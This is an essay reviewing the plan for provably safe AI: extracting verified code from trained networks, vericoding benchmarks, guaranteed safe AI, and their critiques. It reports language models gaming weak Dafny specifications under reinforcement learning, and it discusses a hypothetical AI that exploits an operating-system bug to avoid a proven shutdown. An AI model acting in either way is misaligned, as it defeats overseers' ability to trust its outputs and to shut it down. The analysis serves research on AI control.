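The verified adder is a small example of a much larger plan. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose training a neural network on a task, then having an AI turn what the network learned into ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. People would run the code instead of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro aim to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and they call their plan "the only path" to this in the paper's subtitle.

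### Learn, extract, prove, deploy

Neural networks learn well because a small change in a weight causes a small change in the error, so training can improve the weights step by step. Python programs can't be improved this way because changing one symbol usually breaks them. This advantage of networks matters only during training, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect that ordinary software could replace a network without losing performance once the network has found a good algorithm.

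They divide the work like this:

| Task | Done by |
|---|---|
| Discovering the algorithm and the knowledge it needs | Neural networks, through training |
| Writing the specification | People, with help from AI |
| Writing the code | AI |
| Proving that the code meets the specification | AI |

A language model could write the code directly, or a separate AI could examine the trained network from the inside, which Tegmark and Omohundro call "artificial neuroscience". MIPS takes the second approach for very small networks. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted a benchmark in which researchers try to recover known algorithms from networks trained on them, and the 62 MIPS tasks come close to that.

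The finished program would include its proof. Chips and operating systems would check the proof and run only programs with a valid one, so a stolen or malicious AI would have nothing to run on.

### Why trust a proof from an untrusted AI?

One objection is that the AI that writes the code may be hostile, and both the code and the proof may be too long for anyone to read. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, but to check a given string, a computer just has to confirm that each step follows the rules. The Metamath proof checker is only about 300 lines of Python. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification.

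Proponents expect AI to find long proofs by splitting them up. If every step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. An AI that correctly guesses the halfway point can instead run two 20-step searches, with about 2.1 million candidates in total.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proofs are necessary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may find it. This is true in principle, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But that proof may be far too long for any computer to produce, so a system can be safe even though nobody can prove it.

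### The adder as evidence

In December 2023, two months before the MIPS preprint, Tegmark gave a talk called *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) at an event held by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. He described the plan and then presented the adder as a "toy example of why this is not actually impossible".

The adder is fair evidence for that modest claim, since every stage of the plan happened at least once. But people wrote the specification and the invariants, which they could do because they already knew what addition is. In *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a response to a TED talk with the same example, Mayer (2023) asks how one could prove that a program adds correctly without already having an addition function to compare it with.

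Mayer partly answers this question. One needs to know which properties a correct program must have, and these are usually shorter to state than the program. For example, a specification for factoring large numbers only has to require that the outputs are prime and that their product is the input, while fast factoring algorithms are long and hard to discover. If a network learned a new fast algorithm, extracting and verifying it would be very useful. The adder doesn't test this case, because its algorithm is as well known as its specification.

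### From an AI neuroscientist to self-export

Tegmark gave another short talk with the same title, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), two years later. FAR.AI's page for the talk is dated November 30, 2025, but he probably gave it on December 1 or 2, when FAR.AI held its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*.

This talk is mainly about "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. The adder does not appear in it. Tegmark still wants to get knowledge out of neural networks, but now expects the networks to extract it themselves. He conjectures that the extractable fraction of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence, based on a comparison between cats, which can't code, and people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know. The abstract of a lecture on September 1, 2026, *Neural network interpretability* (Tegmark,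 2026), describes the goal as AI systems that "self-export" their algorithms and knowledge into formally verified code.

This version relies on an AI converting its own knowledge into code, an approach that worried Tegmark and Omohundro in 2023. They wrote that an AI might need to reach AGI level before it could convert all its knowledge, and by then it might be too late. Having a separate AI examine the network was meant to avoid this problem.

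Unlike a program from MIPS, self-exported code need not be connected to the network's internal states. The 2026 abstract calls self-export "the ultimate interpretability challenge", but a correct program alone would not explain the network.

### What does the 96% measure?

According to the summary on FAR.AI's page, Tegmark proposes extracting a network's knowledge into verified code, "achieving 96% verification success requiring only 300 lines of Python". The 96% refers to a different task from verifying programs extracted from networks, and the 300 lines are the length of a proof checker.

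Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, report the percentage in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They used DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that already have specifications. The language model has to add what Dafny needs to complete the proof, such as loop invariants. The task does not involve taking a neural network apart.

The figure also combines the results of several models:

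| Result on DafnyBench | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, best model in June 2024 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, best single model in 2025 | 89% |
| At least one of seven models in 2025 | 96% |

Tegmark describes this as progress from 68% to 96% in a year, but the comparable figure for a single model is 89%, which is still a large improvement. These proofs rely on Dafny and its solver, not on the 300-line checker, which is a much smaller program.

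### How well do language models write verified code?

Vericoding is harder because the model receives only the specification. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages: Dafny; Verus, which adds specifications and proofs to the programming language Rust; and Lean, which mathematicians also use. Each model usually had five attempts and received the error messages after each failure.

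| Language | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

One of the tasks is the problem the adder solves, but for inputs of any length. It belongs to a group of 62 tasks on arithmetic with long numbers, which were among the hardest. At least one model succeeded on 48% of them in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

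Newer models do much better on several tests. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of 849 proof tasks from real system software written in Rust, averaging 15 minutes and about $14 per task. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a system that repeatedly repairs its proofs using Dafny's error messages. It verified 725 of the 782 DafnyBench programs (92.7%) without combining results from different systems.

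The best evidence in Lean comes from *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026), which mechanically translated 159 Rust programs into Lean and gave each a handwritten specification. Coding agents then had up to 100 tool calls to find a proof. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73.0%, including half of the 66 larger programs. GPT-6 Sol came second with 18.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.8%.

Opus 4.5 therefore solved nearly everything in one test and almost nothing in another, probably in part because Verus leaves many routine steps to a solver, while Lean proofs have to spell out more of them. Many of the *AutoSpec* specifications also involve mathematical theorems. Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the language and the kind of task. Li and Wang found that, in Opus 5.5's successful proofs, the longest tenth of the theorems accounted for nearly half of all proof steps. These theorems were mostly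 about loops, recursion and invariants, the same part that people had to supply for the adder.

Whole projects are harder than single programs. *Vero* (2026) asks agents to write the code and proofs for 43 Lean projects with several modules each. The best system completed 27, and ten were not completed by any system. The researchers attribute the remaining difficulty to organising a large project rather than to proving individual statements.

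Agents can already produce proofs longer than anyone would read. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using many Claude Code agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system. The project has 1.6 million lines in the proof language Rocq. The researchers consider most of these lines irrelevant as long as Rocq accepts the proofs and the proofs establish the main theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro expected people to deal with long proofs this way.

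### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro joined a larger group that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model predicts what an AI's outputs would do to its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
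- A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI that controls an electrical grid, the world model would describe the power lines and electricity demand, the specification would forbid overloads, and the verifier would have to approve each switching plan before the grid carries it out.

The main difference from the plan to extract code is that the AI could remain an unreadable neural network, because the verifier can check its outputs instead of its weights. The guarantee can also be weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong. For example, it might be that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) therefore treats provably safe AI as one member of the broader family.

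The adder does not require a world model, because bits and sums are already mathematical objects. Most of the objections concern tasks that are not purely mathematical.

### Can anyone specify harmlessness?

Mayer points out that it is easy to write a specification for a chess program or a theorem prover, but nobody knows how to state formally that a system must not kill people, or even what counts as a person. If the specification is wrong, the proof will guarantee the wrong property.

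Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many valuable properties are much easier to specify, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the 2024 paper by one of its co-authors, adds that a safety specification can list the conditions a particular system must avoid, erring on the side of caution, and does not have to capture everything people want. It also suggests using AI to search for surprising consequences of a draft specification, so that people can correct the draft.

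These replies work best in narrow technical settings. Even according to the same defence, guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Yet the approach is also meant for AI systems that might be able to manipulate people. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how to write a specification that forbids exploiting human psychology. The proposal's best answer is to keep such systems away from people and use them only for tasks with checkable answers. That would be safer but would rule out much of what people want AI for.

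Specifications are also a problem for ordinary programs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 small programming tasks, and judged 80 of the human-written specifications to be wrong. CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. When the specification was sound, the best agent wrote a program and proved it correct in up to 92.3% of cases. For tasks this small, mistakes in human-written specifications now seem to be a bigger obstacle than the proofs.

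An AI can learn to exploit such mistakes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, Tan (2026) rewarded language models whenever Dafny accepted their programs. The score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but partly because the models learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problem. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers after seeing Dafny's errors. On the remaining tasks, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

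This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on proofs from untrusted AI. The proof checker accepted only programs that met their specifications, but nothing pushed the models to do more than the specifications required.

A high verification rate can hide how little has been proved about the programs' outputs. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an existing method that generates Python code by way of Dafny, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had not proved that their outputs were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. The method never asked for postconditions, and the researchers blame the use of verification rate as the metric rather than the method itself.

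Their own system does require them. Even so, 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two benchmarks, most likely because the AI-written specifications did not match the original task descriptions.

### What if the knowledge has no short program?

A proof requires code that can be analysed, and much of what networks learn may not fit into such code. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. People should use explicit software where it performs better, but other tasks will still need neural networks, and someone has to deal with their risks. If verified software performs worse, companies have a reason to keep deploying the networks.

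Tegmark gave a partial answer in the 2023 talk. Most of the numbers in a large language model probably store facts, not algorithms. One could move the facts into a database and prove things only about the much smaller algorithmic part. This would help with a question such as the capital of France, where the algorithm is a simple lookup. (A proof could show that the program returns the stored answer, but not that the stored answer is true.)

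It is less clear how this approach would help with recognising a face or judging whether a sentence is sarcastic. These abilities seem to depend on many weak, interacting clues, and may not reduce to a list of facts or a short algorithm. People are good at both tasks but can't write down how they do them. This counts against the conjecture that the extractable fraction grows with intelligence, because a more capable network may also gain more skills of this kind. Tegmark supports the conjecture only with the comparison between cats and people, and nobody appears to have measured the fraction for any large network.

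All of MIPS's benchmark tasks have known algorithms, most of them very short, so neither its successes nor its failures show whether larger networks contain anything to extract.

Even if extraction worked, verified tools could be dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds notes that anyone can turn a capable tool into an agent with a trivial loop that asks it which action would be best and has a robot carry out the answer. A proof that the tool gives correct answers would not prevent this unless the specification also restricted which questions it may answer.

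### A proof about a model of the world

A proof about a physical system can only be as good as its description of that system. One critic, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of the Mars lander Perseverance. Engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain design errors, but no proof covered the landing or a defective transistor. Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough.

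Defenders reply that a model can be reliable without being exact. It has to cover everything that could really happen, but it can also cover things that could not. If no harm occurs in any case the model covers, none will occur in reality. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees won't overheat.

The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof that their products are safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because we don't even know what all human DNA does. According to the defence of the proposal, nobody has to simulate a whole body. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell would be enough to show that it can't infect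 people. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback the author accepts.

The logic is sound, but the test covers only one kind of harm. A toxin can injure people without any virus entering a cell. A cautious model must include every way harm could occur, and there is no proof that the list is complete. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, another reader calls the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". The reader supports monitoring systems while they run, but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That last point is mistaken because the guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is wrong and to switch to a safer backup if they appear.

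Proofs about software also involve modelling. Li and Wang modelled computers' rounded decimals as exact fractions or real numbers, which makes the proofs easier. A program they proved correct could therefore still give a wrong answer because of rounding.

Mayer imagines an AI with a proof that it will switch itself off within a day. The AI exploits a bug in the Linux operating system, rewrites its own code and keeps running. The proof was valid, but it assumed the operating system worked correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that the operating system and the chips need proofs too, and the xv6 project is a step in that direction. Each additional proof removes an assumption, until the only ones left are about the physical hardware and the people with access to it.

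## Have later methods overcome the limits?

MIPS seems to have failed many of its tasks at the step that assigns whole numbers to a trained network's hidden states. Researchers have since mostly avoided that step instead of improving it. Some train networks that are easier to read, some keep the numbers outside the network, and others have a language model guess the code.

### Direct extensions of MIPS

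Michaud and colleagues ended their preprint with a list of possible extensions, including floating-point variables, much larger networks, and transformers. (Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use information from all earlier positions in a sequence at each position, instead of updating a hidden state step by step.) Three searches of the arXiv preprint server in December 2026 found no paper that extends MIPS itself to floating-point variables or larger RNNs. Such work may exist elsewhere on the web, which the searches did not cover.

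Floating-point variables should be easy to add for affine networks. Linear regression can find the update rule in any coordinates, and the factors would be decimals.

Networks with middle layers are harder to convert because they might store a quantity q as q³ or some other nonlinear function of q. With integers, even spacing between the hidden states shows that we have found the right scale, but continuous variables have no such spacing. We also can't remove their errors by rounding. If a variable must be a whole number, we can round 41.98 to 42, but if decimals are allowed, 41.98 might be correct, so small errors stay and can grow from step to step.

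### A transformer built for extraction

In an ordinary transformer, each position has a long list of numbers, to which the network's modules add their results. Many features overlap in this list, so it is hard to find a variable for which to write a formula. Zhang and colleagues designed their Discrete Transformer to keep the variables apart:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Storage | Keeps each module's result as a separate number that nothing overwrites |
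| Attention head | Copies one number from one position |
| Arithmetic module | Calculates one new number, usually from two stored ones |
| Output | Adds up the stored numbers with fixed weights |

Each module must choose which stored numbers to read. Training by small adjustments cannot handle an all-or-nothing choice, so at first every module reads a weighted mixture of all the stored numbers. A setting called the temperature controls how concentrated the weights are. With the standard formula, options that score 1 and 0 get weights of 52% and 48% at a temperature of 10, but 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training, add random noise to the scores, and gradually switch to a formula that can produce exact zeros. By the end, each module reads particular numbers and each head copies from a particular position.

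For each attention head, the extraction then checks whether the head nearly always copies from a fixed distance back, or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each arithmetic module, it records the inputs and outputs and passes them to PySR, a symbolic regression program that improves formulas by random variation and selection. Finally, it works backwards from the output, replacing each stored number with its definition.

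For the parity of the last two bits, where x is the current bit and p the previous one, the resulting program calculates

m = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

y = −0.56m + 0.17x + 0.17p

Multiplying this out gives roughly 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to x + p − 2xp, which is exactly XOR when x and p are bits.

Training therefore makes the network's wiring discrete, but its numbers can still be decimals. This matters for the running total modulo 3. PySR had no remainder operation, so it imitated one with fractions. If s is the previous output plus the new number, the program is approximately

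m = 1.25/(s + 0.59) + 1.05/(s − 2.53) − 1.69

y = 0.155s − 0.53m

| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's output | −0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| Right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The formula works for sums up to 4, the largest possible if every input is 0, 1 or 2, and fails at 5. The MIPS program, `(b+a)%3`, works for any whole numbers.

### Results on the MIPS tasks

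Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 24 tasks with whole numbers, and its programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of them. Their table gives MIPS a perfect score on 21, but two of these, the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, are not in the MIPS benchmark. The benchmark instead has the maximum and minimum of all numbers so far, and MIPS failed on both. Of the 22 tasks the two studies share, MIPS solved 19 and the Discrete Transformer solved 18.

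The comparison includes only three of the 30 tasks that MIPS failed, and the Discrete Transformer also failed those three. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operations cannot express, such as recognizing palindromes. The running maximum would have been a fair test, and the Discrete Transformer would very probably have passed it, because the formula it found for the larger of two numbers can also be applied to the previous maximum and the new number.

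Its four failures have a clear cause:

| Task | Program's accuracy | Program's mean squared error | Network's training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Object in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 112 | 112 |
| Balanced parentheses | 0.98 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer are about as inaccurate as the networks, so the extraction worked but the networks had not fully learned the tasks. The restrictions that make the Discrete Transformer readable also seem to make it harder to train. In the MIPS benchmark, every network had perfect accuracy, so the failures there came from extraction.

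Another difference is that, for tasks that require memory, the Discrete Transformer receives the earlier outputs as part of its input. To calculate a running total, it only has to add the new number to the previous output, so there is no hidden memory to decode. Binary addition is harder because the carry does not appear in the output, so the network would have to compute it from the digits of the previous column.

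Zhang and colleagues argue that MIPS is limited because its integer autoencoder must approximate continuous hidden states with discrete ones after training. They are right about decimals, since their method produced accurate programs for five tasks that MIPS cannot represent, including a moving average and a damped spring, with typical errors below 0.01. But for whole numbers, their results show no advantage over quantizing after training. They also did not test their method on the majority tasks, where Michaud and colleagues attribute MIPS's failure to continuous memory.

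The architecture influences which algorithm the network learns. For the undamped spring, the Discrete Transformer normally finds the same rule as MIPS, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When the researchers hid the last two positions from it, it found

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

This is equally correct, and we can derive it by applying the usual rule to yₜ₋₁. Researchers can use such restrictions to look for a particular form of a law.

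The method does not work on networks already trained in the ordinary way. Its modules also limit what it can learn. A small two-layer version with two inputs per arithmetic module failed on the parity of the last three bits, a task MIPS solved, but a version with three inputs per module succeeded. Zhang and colleagues add that tasks that require passing information along the sequence may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

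### Keeping the numbers outside the network

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) store large numbers outside the hidden state, on an unlimited grid of squares. At each step, their network reads the symbol in one square, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring square. The hidden state only has to record which stage of the calculation the network has reached, so a few dozen states can be enough for numbers with thousands of digits.

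The update is simpler than in an ordinary RNN:

hₜ = A[xₜ]hₜ₋₁

Each symbol x has its own matrix A[x], and there is no nonlinear function. Each symbol also has two matrices that score the possible symbols to write and the possible moves. The network writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move.

To train it, the researchers write a program for the schoolbook method and record what that program reads, writes and does next. The network learns to predict these actions without seeing the program's internal state. The best runs generalized to far longer numbers:

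| Task | Numbers in the hidden state | Recorded calculations | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The tests included numbers that repeat a single digit, which can cause very long carries. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and the network got every step right. Depending on the task, only two to five of the nine training schedules reached the maximum length on all tests.

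Another network learned to simulate Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that work on a tape. It reads a machine's description from the grid and carries out the instructions. After training on 75 recorded runs of five machines, with inputs of at most five symbols, it correctly simulated those machines and five new ones on inputs of 500 symbols.

### Extracting the controller

Papazov and colleagues extract a finite state machine, which they call a controller, in two ways. One groups the hidden states after training:

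1. Run the network on sample inputs and record its hidden states and actions.
2. Link any two hidden states that are closer than a threshold, and treat each connected group as one state.
3. If the same group and symbol lead to several groups, merge those groups.
4. If a group contains two different actions for the same symbol, halve the threshold and start again.

Hopcroft's algorithm then merges equivalent states. van Rossem and Saxe also joined nearby hidden states, but with a fixed threshold.

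The other way is annealing, which pushes the network towards discrete transitions before anyone extracts them. It requires a version of the network in which each column of a matrix contains probabilities, for example of moving from one state to each possible next state. After ordinary training, the researchers continue for 5,000 updates with an added penalty for each column:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

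The penalty is 0.5 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for 1 and 0. Its weight rose from 0.00001 to 100,000, and by the end the largest probability in every column was above 0.9999997. Choosing the most likely option in each column gives the transition table.

| Task | States in the researchers' program | States after grouping | States after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
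| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | – |
| Simulating Turing machines | 15 | 44 | 28 |

These results allow a more direct comparison of discretizing during and after training than the Discrete Transformer results do. Grouping after training worked on all five tasks. There are no annealing results for decimal arithmetic because the version with probabilities could not learn even small sets of decimal examples. Its probabilities moved to extremes too early, and training stalled.

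Where both methods worked, annealing produced smaller machines than grouping did, and their tables were complete. Grouping leaves a gap in the table wherever a combination of state and symbol never occurred. Hopcroft's algorithm cannot merge two states if one has a gap where the other has an entry, which may explain some of the extra states in grouping's machines.

Both methods produce a table of states without named variables rather than the kind of program that MIPS writes, and 182 states are a lot to read. Papazov and colleagues also need a complete worked procedure for training, so someone must already know the algorithm, whereas MIPS needs only inputs and outputs. Ordinary RNNs and GRUs also learned binary arithmetic up to the maximum test lengths, but the researchers report extraction only for their own type of network.

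### When does a proof apply to the network?

The researchers proved all eight extracted controllers correct for inputs of any length. Each proof matches the controller's states with stages of the handwritten program and shows that matching states take the same action and lead to matching states. For binary addition after grouping, this requires 50 checks. The proof also needs an invariant for the grid, namely that after k digits of the second number, the running result equals the first number plus the value of those k digits.

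A program checks the finite list of transitions. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the ordinary mathematical proofs that extend the result to every length, and the researchers verified them.

Tests could not have replaced these proofs. The researchers constructed a 14-state controller that matches the handwritten program on every binary addition of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers, an input length up to which testing would be enough. Such an algorithm could be used to determine whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

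The proofs carry over from the extracted controllers to the trained networks only under an additional condition, which depends on the extraction method.

After grouping, the network and the controller will always agree if no further run of the network would change the extracted table, because every step the network ever takes would then already have an entry. For binary addition, the table stopped changing after 4 of 100 runs. The evidence is much weaker for decimal multiplication, where the table was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000.

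After annealing, the condition is

μ > ε + 2ρ

In an ideal discrete state, one hidden number is 1 and the others are 0. μ is the smallest lead of the right action's score over any other score in such a state. ε is the largest total difference between the real hidden numbers and the ideal ones, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. The matrix entries lie between 0 and 1, so a deviation of ε can reduce the lead by at most ε. Rounding can lower the right score by ρ and raise another by ρ, which reduces the lead by at most 2ρ. If μ is 0.98, ε is 0.3 and ρ is 0.01, the lead is still at least 0.66, so the network chooses the right action.

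But ε has to hold at every step of every run, however long, and probabilities very close to 1 do not guarantee this. If a ten-millionth leaks into wrong states at each step, the worst-case total after 50 million steps is 5, but the lead can never exceed 1. In the tests, networks of this kind stayed correct for tens of millions of steps, so the leaks apparently do not add up like this. However, Papazov and colleagues have not proved either condition. For the small addition network from MIPS, checking regions around its four clusters, as described earlier, could provide the guarantee.

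### Having a language model write the code

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, studied trained transformers with up to about three billion parameters, far larger than any network in the MIPS benchmark. They looked at attention heads, the parts that determine how much each word draws on other words. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 examples of the head's attention weights and asked for a Python function that predicts the weights from the sentence. Claude could revise the function once after seeing where it did well and badly. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150.

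The researchers score a program by comparing the attention weights it predicts with the real ones. They take the smaller of the two weights for each word, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger weights. Suppose an attention head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the score is 54%. A score of 70% means the program puts about 18% of the attention on the wrong words.

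The median score was up to 70%, depending on the model. The main text gives averages of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but the appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. These scores use the best program in the whole collection for each head, which in GPT-2 and TinyLlama was almost always written for a different head. The programs written for each head averaged only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama.

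Hayes and colleagues then replaced the attention weights in the running models with the programs' predictions, starting with the best matches. The rest of each head, including what it copies from the words it attends to, remained neural. Replacing the weights in a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. They could replace the weights in up to 30–40% of heads without a significant loss on question-answering tests. They conclude that their method almost completely captures what these heads do.

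On the question-answering tests, deleting the heads worked about as well as replacing them with the programs until roughly half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama were affected. Many of these heads mostly attend to the first word, and their contribution hardly matters. The perplexity results are better evidence for the programs. Deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, although in TinyLlama there was no difference for roughly the first quarter of the heads.

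A language model can also write programs without looking inside the network. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford student project, Tey and Jiang used only the inputs and outputs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One program recommends a house if it costs less than $150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 away from a school (the unit is not given). Its answers matched Gemini's in 87% of test cases. Another program imitates how Gemini picks a favourite from two numbers. It always returns the second, which matched Gemini's choice 72% of the time.

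### Why approximate agreement is not enough for a proof

An approximate program may be wrong. The Discrete Transformer's binary adder has an accuracy of 0.99, so no one can prove that it always adds correctly. For most attention heads, it is unclear what one would prove, because nobody has specified where the head should attend.

As with the MIPS adder, proving something about the program doesn't prove it about the network. We can easily prove that Tey and Jiang's program never recommends a $200,000 house, since it requires a price below $150,000. But Gemini disagreed with the program in 13% of test cases, and may well recommend such a house in some of them.

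A higher average does not solve this problem. If a program matches a network on 99.9% of steps and any mismatch changes the result, the two agree on only about 37% of 1,000-step calculations, assuming the mismatches are independent. An attention head can also have a high average score and still behave completely differently on a particular sentence.

Still, a proof can allow small differences between the network's numbers and the program's. The condition for annealed networks allows the hidden state to deviate, as long as the deviation is always too small to change an action. But a proof needs a limit on the error for *every* permitted input, and neither the attention scores nor the agreement with Gemini provides one.
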